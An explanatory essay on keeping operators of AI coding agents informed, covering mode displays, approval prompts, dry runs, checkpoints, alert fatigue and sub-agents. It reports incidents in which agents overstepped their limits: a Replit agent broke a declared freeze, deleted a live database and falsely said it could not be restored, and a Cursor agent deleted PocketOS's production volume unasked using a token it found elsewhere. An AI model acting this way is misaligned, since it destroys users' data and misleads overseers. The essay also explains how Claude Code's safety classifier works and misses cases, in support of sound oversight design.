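| Test or live environment | Decides whose data a command changes | No sign in the label; perhaps a name in a command |
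| Account and credentials | Decide what the agent can reach and in whose name | No sign in the label |
| Earlier conversation still available to the model | Decides whether old instructions still have any influence | No sign in the label |
| Settings of sub-agents, the helper agents that an agent starts | Decide what the helpers may do | The label shows the main session's mode; in auto mode, a helper's own mode setting has no effect |

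By default, auto mode lets the agent read a project's ".env" file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and send a credential to the service it belongs to. If that file contains the live database's password, the agent could connect to the database without a prompt, and the label would still be "auto mode on".

The classifier may catch some of the resulting errors. By default it blocks changes such as production deployments and the deletion of important resources that the operator didn't name. But when Claude Code itself sends an action to the classifier, it includes the operator's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the verdict. In the test-records case, the classifier would receive the operator's phrase "test records" but not the real customers' names that came back from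 the database, which a colleague looking at the screen could see.

The row on sub-agents describes a software version of the *Royal Majesty*'s problem, in which one component's state didn't reach the display that people were watching. Suppose an operator configures a sub-agent to run in plan mode so that it can only review code. If the main session is in auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and applies the main session's rules. The operator's configuration file still contains the words "plan mode", so the operator may still believe that the sub-agent can only review code.

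### A mode that exists only in words

If an operator tells a language agent "don't change anything until I'm back", the agent will probably agree, but the software may remain in the same state, with access to the same files. The operator can mistake the agent's reply for confirmation that a mode has been switched on.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on code and actions, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation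 of development and live databases, and said the company was working on a mode for planning and chat only.

Most of what outsiders know about the agent's behaviour comes from Lemkin's posts, which don't establish why it ran the command. It is clear, though, that Lemkin thought the project was frozen when the software had no frozen state, only an agent with write access and a conversation that contained the word "freeze". The agent was at fault because it broke an explicit instruction, but Lemkin's belief also mattered, because anyone who thinks a freeze is in force has less reason to remove the agent's access.

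According to Claude Code's documentation, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape only what the model tries to do. Auto mode offers protection between the two. If the operator writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the action until the operator lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that a condition for lifting it has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the restriction, and the message containing it may disappear when the software compresses a long conversation to fit the model's limit. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores and enforces.

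A restriction given in words can therefore stop applying without anyone lifting it. The operator still remembers giving it, and may even be able to scroll up and read it, after the model has lost access to it.

### What a mode display has to do

A mode display should be where the operator is already looking. On the *Royal Majesty*, the letters "DR" were on the receiver while the officers watched the radar map. An operator looks at the input box when writing an instruction to an agent and at the approval prompt when deciding whether to allow an action, so both should show "LIVE customer database" if the agent is connected to it. Better still, the mode can be part of the information the operator needs anyway. After the Strasbourg accident, the A320's window was changed to show a vertical speed as "-3300" instead of "-33", which is much harder to mistake for "-3.3" even if the pilot never looks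 at the mode sign.

The display also has to announce mode changes, especially those the operator didn't make, and give the cause. For example, if an administrator turns off auto mode during a session, Claude Code shows "auto mode disabled by settings". After three blocked actions, a good message might be "Auto mode paused because three actions were blocked. Approving this one turns it back on." The announcement should stay visible until the operator has had a reasonable chance to see it. Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch for people whose eyes are busy, but thought researchers had barely begun to study what works. To keep operators reading the announcements, the display should announce only changes that affect what the next instruction will do.

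The operator should be able to see what a mode permits without knowing its name. "Edits and deletes files in this folder without asking" is longer than "accept edits on", but the operator can learn from it what the agent is allowed to do. There isn't room to spell out every state this way all the time, so it helps to have fewer modes, which was Sarter and Woods's first remedy. In the test-records case, the simplest way to do that would be to give the agent no access to the live database during test work. The display should take any remaining state from the software that enforces it, not from the conversation. If the operator asks for a freeze and the software can't impose one, the agent should say so, because "Understood, I won't change anything" will leave the operator believing that the data is locked.

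## Telling the operator before an action what it will change

An operator can know that an agent is connected to the live database and still not know that its next command will remove 41,000 records. The mode display shows only the connection, so the operator also needs a preview of what the command will change.

### Forms of advance notice

The simplest preview is a plan in ordinary language, which the agent writes out before waiting for the operator to agree. This works well when the instruction was vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent went to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that mentioned the server would have let the user correct this. Because a plan repeats the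 instruction back, it can also help the operator notice a slip in what they typed. But if the agent has accepted a false belief from the operator, the plan will repeat that belief.

A diff is a line-by-line view of proposed changes to a file, with the old text next to the new. It is good for spotting a wrong file, a wrong value or a change much larger than the operator expected. It can also reveal some of the operator's own misunderstandings. Suppose an operator asks for a timeout of 30, thinking the program counts in seconds. The diff shows the old value, 5000, which suggests that the program counts in milliseconds. Diffs get harder to use as they grow. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. A diff also covers only text, so it can't show what happens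 when the agent runs a command or calls another company's service.

In a dry run, the software works out what a command would do without doing it. Before a deletion, for example, it can run the same selection but only count the records and display a few. This is the best protection against the test-records mistake, because the count and the customers' names come from the actual target rather than the operator's description of it. The dry run must use the same connection as the real command, because a dry run in the test database would find a few hundred harmless records and strengthen the operator's false belief.

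Many tools have no dry run, but software can sometimes hold back the changes instead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that lets an agent's commands run but keeps the changes in a holding area until the user accepts or discards them. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The file system can't hold back a payment or a deletion on someone else's server.

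An approval prompt pauses the agent before a single action so that the operator can approve or reject it. The prompt can contain any of the information above, but it often shows only the command. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. An operator who sees only the command may catch a slip if the mistyped name appears in it, but can catch a mistake only if they can work out the effect from the code.

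A checkpoint pauses the agent partway through a task so that the operator can confirm the work so far. It helps catch mistakes that people recognise only from results. An operator who has asked an agent to rename 500 photos by date might see from the first 20 that the camera's clock was wrong. By then the agent has renamed those 20, so a checkpoint needs to come before the first step that nobody can undo.

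### Where to put a checkpoint

Too many checkpoints waste the operator's time, and too few let an error spread. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a common sequence. People confirmed whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work. In outline, the expected time spent on checking and repairing a stretch of steps that ends in a checkpoint is:

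confirmation time + chance of an error in the stretch × (diagnosis time + correction time + redo time)

If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − pⁿ. At 90% per step, that is 19% for two steps and 65% for ten. Letting the agent take more steps between confirmations reduces the number of confirmations, but an error becomes more likely and takes longer to find and correct. The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task and works backwards from the last step to find the quickest schedule of confirmations.

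The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Almost all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time with checkpoints. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more.

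The errors in this experiment were the agent's, such as applying an edit to the wrong part of an image, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about operators' errors. But an operator's false belief usually affects the instruction from the start, so it resembles an early error. The simulated agents got only 87.5% to 93% of their steps right. The model would schedule fewer checkpoints for a more reliable agent, which makes sense for the agent's errors but not for the operator's, because a more reliable agent doesn't stop its operator from misjudging which database the agent is connected to. The model also accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions might need a checkpoint however accurate the agent is.

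### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

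The agent needed an API token for that, which works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes, including live ones. The agent sent Railway a single request with the command "volumeDelete" and a volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

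The backups Crane knew of were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

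Railway recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the PocketOS incident. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and the deletion had only made the volume's backups look unavailable. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the route meant for software, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway extended the 48 hours to the API after the PocketOS incident.

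The agent was at fault for deleting something on a guess, without being asked. Crane had made an earlier mistake in believing that the token could only manage domains. Nothing in ordinary use revealed the mistake, because the token managed domains perfectly well. The best place to expose it was the screen where Crane created the token, with a notice such as "This token can delete any database in your account, including live ones." Crane says Railway had no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

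There was another chance to prevent the deletion just before it happened, but a preview written by the agent might not have helped. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Agents can be wrong about why they acted, but if this explanation was right, the agent's preview would have described the target as a staging volume. Crane might still have refused, since the job didn't call for a deletion, but the decision would have been based on false information. The preview should therefore take its description of the target from the system that will carry out the action, in this case Railway's.

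### A poor prompt and a good one

A typical approval prompt for the same call might look like this:

> Allow the agent to run this command?
>
> `curl -X POST [Railway API] -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]" -d 'volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")'`
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

It is accurate, and an expert might stop at "volumeDelete". But few people know their volumes by identification number, and the prompt doesn't mention that this one is live. A better prompt would be:

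> Permanently delete the LIVE PocketOS database?
>
> Target: volume 3d2c42fb, in production (not staging)
>
> What will go: 1 volume, with all current customer data and every backup stored on it
>
> Undo: none by this route. If you delete it from the Railway dashboard, you can undo that for 48 hours.
>
> Not in your request: you asked for work in staging and did not ask for any deletion. The agent is using a token from an unrelated file.
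>
> Keep the database / Type the volume's name to delete it

The item count "1 volume" is correct but sounds trivial, so the prompt also has to list what the volume contains. The line about undoing also includes a safer way to delete the volume, in case the operator does want it deleted.

Railway could show what would be deleted, what it contained and how to undo the deletion. Only the software around the agent could show what the operator had asked for, because Railway had no record of the request. A good confirmation prompt may therefore need information from two companies' systems.

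The line about the request would expose the agent's error at PocketOS. In the test-records case, the agent is doing what the operator asked, so only the lines about the target and the contents would help.

### How people respond to prompts

A good prompt helps only if the operator reads it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys.

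Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. They most often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools this way, at 36%. The PocketOS call was of this type. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't, at 70% against 43%.

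Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only three prompts in a hundred were for something undesirable. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject a plan just to improve it.

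An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, and partway through each session the software replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to click, and none of the testers had their own files at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts. Even so, these limitations don't easily explain why 86% of testers approved a dangerous command.

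People also approve questionable actions described in plain language, so the difficulty of reading commands may be only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set standing rules in advance ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

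| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and when asked, they mostly said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The difference between this group and the group asked to approve every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model-review group did not. Yan's data don't show why the rule-writers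 approved more. Unlike the other groups, they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

Some of these approvals weren't errors. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the help. Other approvals look more like lapses of attention. In 56 cases, the rule-writers were asked to approve something they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24. Yan's prompts showed the action and any recipient or amount, but didn't mention that the user hadn't asked for the action. Adding that line, as in the good prompt above, might have helped, but the study didn't test it.

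All of these experiments measure whether people stop an agent from doing something wrong. Operators are probably worse at catching their own mistakes, because the prompt describes something they asked for.

### When prompts become habit

The main objection to approval prompts is habituation, in which people stop paying attention to prompts that appear often and seldom matter. If one prompt in 200 is for something harmful, an operator who approves them all unread makes the right choice 99.5% of the time and saves much effort. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". On this view, each unnecessary prompt also makes operators pay less attention to the necessary ones, so adding a prompt can make an operator less safe.

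Something similar happens with people who review agents' finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve. The effort they put into comments suggested habit more than a considered change in trust, which an agent's good work might have justified.

One option is to ask for approval less often. If an action is easy to reverse, the software can let it go ahead and offer an undo, which Railway now keeps available for 48 hours. Zhong and colleagues found that agents using their file system completed 112 routine tasks as successfully as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. Operators can settle other requests in advance by agreeing on what the agent may do without asking. If designers don't reduce the prompts, users will do so in cruder ways. By June 2026,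 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules to allow shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

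Yan's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts is not enough to stop them from approving actions they didn't request. The people who wrote rules saw far fewer prompts than those asked to approve each action, but they approved a larger share of the unrequested actions.

Designers can also rank prompts by consequence, so that the rare serious one looks and works differently. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it can't. Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. This fits what developers say. Most say they already look harder at deletions, and 65% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed want the agent to check in before it changes critical or live code.

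Software has to recognise a serious action before it can rank it, which is difficult. Yan built a classifier that uses tools' names and descriptions to sort them by consequence. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. A general-purpose tool has no fixed consequence. At PocketOS, the agent used "curl", an ordinary program for sending web requests, and the danger came entirely from the request it sent.

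Automated review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, removes most prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so asking them as well would have added very little. An earlier version of the classifier did less well when Anthropic tested it on real cases, missing 17% of 52 occasions when an agent had overstepped its instructions.

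In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An operator's own mistakes are even harder for such a classifier to catch, because the operator really has consented to the action.

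Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated reviewer can spare the operator hundreds of routine prompts, but it can't tell which database the operator meant. If it can find out which one the agent is connected to, the best it can do is stop a deletion and ask whether the operator meant that database.

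## Keeping the operator informed while the agent works

An agent may need several minutes to delete 41,000 records in batches. During that time, an operator who overlooked the number in the preview can still notice it and save most of the records by stopping the agent. To do that, the operator needs to see what the agent is doing and why, what it expects to happen next, and whether it is making progress.

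### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts this information into three levels for people who supervise military robots. It adapts the levels from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. The right-hand column applies the levels to the test-records case.

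| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal, progress and proposed actions | "Deleting old records from the LIVE customer database. 3,200 of 41,000 deleted." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Selecting by date alone, because I assume every record here is a test record." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and what it is unsure of | "About six minutes left. I haven't confirmed that a backup exists." |

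Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues thought an operator might not always need all three. An operator in a hurry could perhaps decide from the proposed action and its expected outcome, without seeing the reasoning.

Neither the model nor Sheridan and Verplank's scale requires a message to name the database, so "Deleting old test records, 8% complete" meets level 1 of the model. A useful status message also names what the agent is changing, here the database.

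Progress is harder to report than activity. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff et al., 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, ranks how well an agent can evaluate its own work. At the lowest level, the agent can narrate what it is doing. At higher levels, it can detect whether a finished task succeeded, and then predict whether an unfinished one will. The framework is a proposal without experiments, but the ranking is useful because an agent can narrate every click while making no progress. An agent deleting records can easily count them, but one fixing a bug has no total to count towards, and its most honest status may be "Third attempt, same test still failing."

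### What more information did for performance, workload and trust

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested how transparency affects people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. At the lowest level of transparency, participants saw only the basic plans. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

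*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, gives the results for the two higher levels and their gains over the lowest. The first row follows from these figures.

| What participants saw | Accepted a right recommendation | Rejected a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plans | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
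| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With five right recommendations for every three wrong ones, the share of correct decisions participants made rose from about 68% to about 86%. The reasoning helped them with both right and wrong recommendations. The uncertainty helped them reject wrong recommendations but made almost no difference with right ones. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload.

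Trust also rose, but only trust in the agent's choice of plan, and only between the lowest and highest levels. Chen and colleagues wanted operators to trust an agent as much as it deserved, so a display that revealed an unreliable agent should lower trust. In this experiment, people accepted more of the agent's good advice and less of its bad advice, which is better evidence of success than the rise in trust.

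More detail doesn't always help. In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy while an agent advised them on the route. When the agent gave a reason for changing the route, such as dense fog, they accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it also gave the time of the fog report, they did no better than people given no reason. In a third experiment, people monitoring a robotic squad member understood the situation best when they saw what it predicted. That clear advantage disappeared when they also saw its uncertainty, although in Mercado's study uncertainty was the addition that most helped people reject bad plans.

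For a broader view, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Their results depended on what the person had to do:

- In six studies, people responded to an agent's proposals. They generally judged the proposals better when they could see more of the agent's workings, and their workload did not rise.
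- In five, people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. Most of these studies found some improvement in awareness or performance, with little effect on workload.
- In the remaining six, people only monitored, and the benefits were unclear.

Only two of the 17 experiments found a higher workload. The review did not cover trust, and the three studies of trust that Bhaskara discusses disagree about which information raises it. Twelve of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the task, often students. A later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with an automatic collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance with such a system, but again none on workload.

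In one experiment covered by the review, licensed nuclear control-room operators responded faster and noticed more problems when information about the automation appeared next to the plant components it controlled. In another, an agent ran the whole plant, and the operators noticed fewer plant problems when separate displays showed the agent's activities than when they didn't have those displays. The reviewers suggest that the operators couldn't watch the agent and the plant at once, and that the new displays drew their attention. An AI agent's operator could easily have the same trouble with a panel of scrolling reasoning beside the files the agent is changing.

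### A status window for work in the background

Operators often start an agent and then do something else. Before designing a status display for them, Chang, Xu and colleagues (*Sidekick*, 2026) surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and spoke to three specialists in computer-use agents, which operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. Many switched to other work during long tasks. When they came back now and then to check, they had to reconstruct what had happened from logs and long chat histories.

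Sidekick is a prototype that sits between such an agent and its user. A small window stays on top of the user's other work, with a one-sentence summary, a miniature of the agent's screen and a colour. After each action, a second model compares screenshots from before and after, and judges whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current sub-goal. The colour depends on how many actions in a row have failed:

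| Failed actions in a row | Colour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Green | The agent continues |
| 4 to 6 | Yellow | The agent continues |
| 7 or 8 | Orange | The agent continues |
| 9 | Red | Sidekick pauses the agent |

When the user comes back, Sidekick replays what the agent did. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick speaks the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen.

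Thirty participants tried it in eight-minute sessions. They solved arithmetic problems while the agent copied scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers had told the agent to put two random errors in each column. Participants gained three points for each correct entry and lost twelve for each wrong one, which gave them a reason to check the agent's work. They gained one point for each arithmetic problem they got right and lost one for each they got wrong.

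The study had four conditions. In one, participants did both jobs themselves. In the other three, they had the agent and either an ordinary chat window, chat plus a small window of text summaries whose colour never changed, or Sidekick.

| | Chat | Text in a small window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
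| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Average time on each check of the agent | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |

Participants left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat, and their arithmetic was no worse. They didn't spend significantly more time checking, and average checking time was lowest with Sidekick. Participants working alone scored about 115 in total.

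The small text window did no better than chat, even though it was always in view. Some participants couldn't read it and calculate at the same time. Its steady colour misled at least one participant, who said it "made it seem everything was fine", though nothing in the window was designed to mean that. People may read a colour that never changes as a sign that somebody or something is checking, although it carries no information.

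The overall result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Sidekick's total score was clearly better than the text window's, but its advantage over plain chat could be chance (p = 0.079). Some participants found all the signals distracting, and one wanted only a colour on demand. The task was simple and repetitive, and the participants came from the researchers' own institution and had an average age under 23.

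It's also unclear which part of Sidekick was responsible for the result, because the study compared whole packages. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but the window may have stayed green through many of the planted errors, since two isolated wrong entries in a column need not produce four failed actions in a row. The replay or the miniature screen could have exposed those errors.

More importantly, the planted errors were mistakes by the agent. Sidekick's second model checks each action against the request, and in the test-records case every deletion matches the request. The window would probably stay green while the agent deleted the customer records, giving the operator one more reason to think nothing was wrong. A safer label for green would be something like "Matches your request", because the model checks only that. The miniature screen might help more, if a customer's name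 happened to be legible on it.

### Why a sensitive alert is soon ignored

Sidekick waits for several failures before it changes colour. Alerting the operator at the first sign of trouble works badly when trouble is rare.

Three numbers determine how many alerts are worth the operator's attention. The hit rate is the share of real errors that set off the alert, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that set it off anyway, and the base rate is the share of all steps that are wrong. By Bayes' rule:

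share of alerts that are true = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags only 2% of correct steps, which sounds excellent. An agent takes 10,000 steps and gets 10 of them wrong. The detector flags 9.5 of the errors on average, along with about 200 of the 9,990 correct steps. Only 4.5% of the alerts are true, so the operator has to investigate about 22 of them to find one error. The same detector is much more useful with a worse agent:

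| Wrong steps | True alerts per 10,000 steps | False alerts per 10,000 steps | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |

As agents improve, an unchanged alert becomes less believable. Making the alert more sensitive hardly helps, since even a perfect hit rate would raise the figure in the bottom row only from 4.5% to 4.8%. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

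Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people depend on alerts. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions when it is silent. They name a high false-alarm rate as the most likely reason for people to stop using automation altogether. An operator who has checked 20 false alerts will reasonably start to ignore alerts, so a less sensitive detector that raises fewer false ones can lead operators to catch more errors. As an illustration, if operators act on alerts about as often as the alerts are true, those using the detector above would catch about 4% of the errors. If a detector found only 70% of errors but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of correct steps, 41% of its alerts would be true, and its operators would catch about 29% of the errors.

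One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several failures in a row, as Sidekick does. If the second model wrongly failed 2% of good actions at random, it would almost never fail four good actions in a row. Its real mistakes probably come in clusters, for example when it can't interpret a particular program, but the rule should still help. The rule suits an agent that is stuck. It can't prevent a single disastrous action, such as the request that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so actions like that need to be checked before they run.

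If a detector compares actions with the instruction, its alerts provide no information about the operator's own mistakes. The detector is no more likely to go off when the instruction rests on a false belief than when it doesn't, so its hit rate for such mistakes equals its false-alarm rate. By the formula, the share of true alerts then equals the base rate. A better trigger would be something more likely to happen when the operator is wrong, such as a deletion that has already removed ten times as many records as the test database ever held.

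### Several agents at once

Many agents now divide their work between sub-agents. Suppose the main agent in the test-records case gives the deletion to one helper and asks two others to update the documentation. The operator sees "Cleaning up test data: 2 of 3 helpers finished." The third helper, which is handling the deletion, is connected to the live database but has not reported this because nobody asked. By describing the data as "test records", the main agent passed the operator's false belief to a helper that may have seen none of the original conversation.

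Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe failures in which an agent doesn't provide information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. They also point out that when planning, acting and evaluating are separate roles, the exchanges between them can obscure something important before anyone sees an output. A main agent's summary of its helpers is therefore a poor source for their status. The software that runs the helpers can directly display which accounts and connections each is using.

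Watching every helper separately isn't realistic. If each of ten helpers has a 99% chance of doing its part correctly, there is about a 10% chance that at least one goes wrong, and the operator doesn't know which. Ten helpers also produce ten times as many false alerts as one. The detector from the previous example would produce about 200 false alerts by the time each helper had taken 1,000 steps.

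Hospitals have a similar problem at the stations where staff watch many patients' monitors. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that dozens of readings clutter the displays, and that one emergency nearby can leave nobody watching the other patients. An operator dealing with one helper's problem may likewise be unable to watch the rest. It would make sense for the other helpers to wait until the operator is free before taking any step that can't be undone.

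Chang and colleagues suggest a combined view for several agents, with an overall measure of progress and colours for conflicts or for one agent waiting on another. They haven't tested it. For operators' mistakes, a useful overview would probably be a short list of what the helpers can change:

| Helper | Changing | State |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old records | LIVE customer database | 3,200 of 41,000 deleted |
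| Update the guide | Documentation folder | Finished |
| Update the examples | Documentation folder | Finished |

The first row stands out even to someone who doesn't know how the main agent divided the work. With 30 helpers the list would be too long, so the software would have to put the helpers that can do lasting damage at the top.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Better displays assume an operator who is able to use them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability is itself at risk, in a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

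1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and neither testing beforehand nor reviewing the output catches every error. Someone therefore has to supervise them while they run.
2. Good supervision takes sustained attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what is going on.
3. Current agents make this difficult. The user has to get the job done and supervise it too, faces more material than anyone can read, and keeps having to approve things.
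4. Long use of automation weakens the abilities in step 2, because people get less practice and become passive.
5. Developers may train later systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken supervision further.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers should consider the supervisor's needs as important as the agent's capabilities.

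The third step is well supported. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, which shows that supervision can fail badly within a single session. The fourth step is less certain because it combines two effects that may have different causes. A break would help with the concentration people lose over an hour of approving prompts, but not with the skill they may lose over months of not doing the work.

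Much of the evidence on skill comes from related activities. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and they call this initial evidence. Other support comes from users' accounts of their experience. None of it comes from tracking people who supervise agents over a long period and measuring whether they get worse at supervising. If they do, delegation may be a bigger cause than oversight, because someone who hands over all their database work and never checks it gets even less practice than someone who supervises closely.

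The fifth step is a hypothesis, which the paper presents as a potential loop. It would happen only if developers used approvals as a training signal without independently checking whether the work was good.

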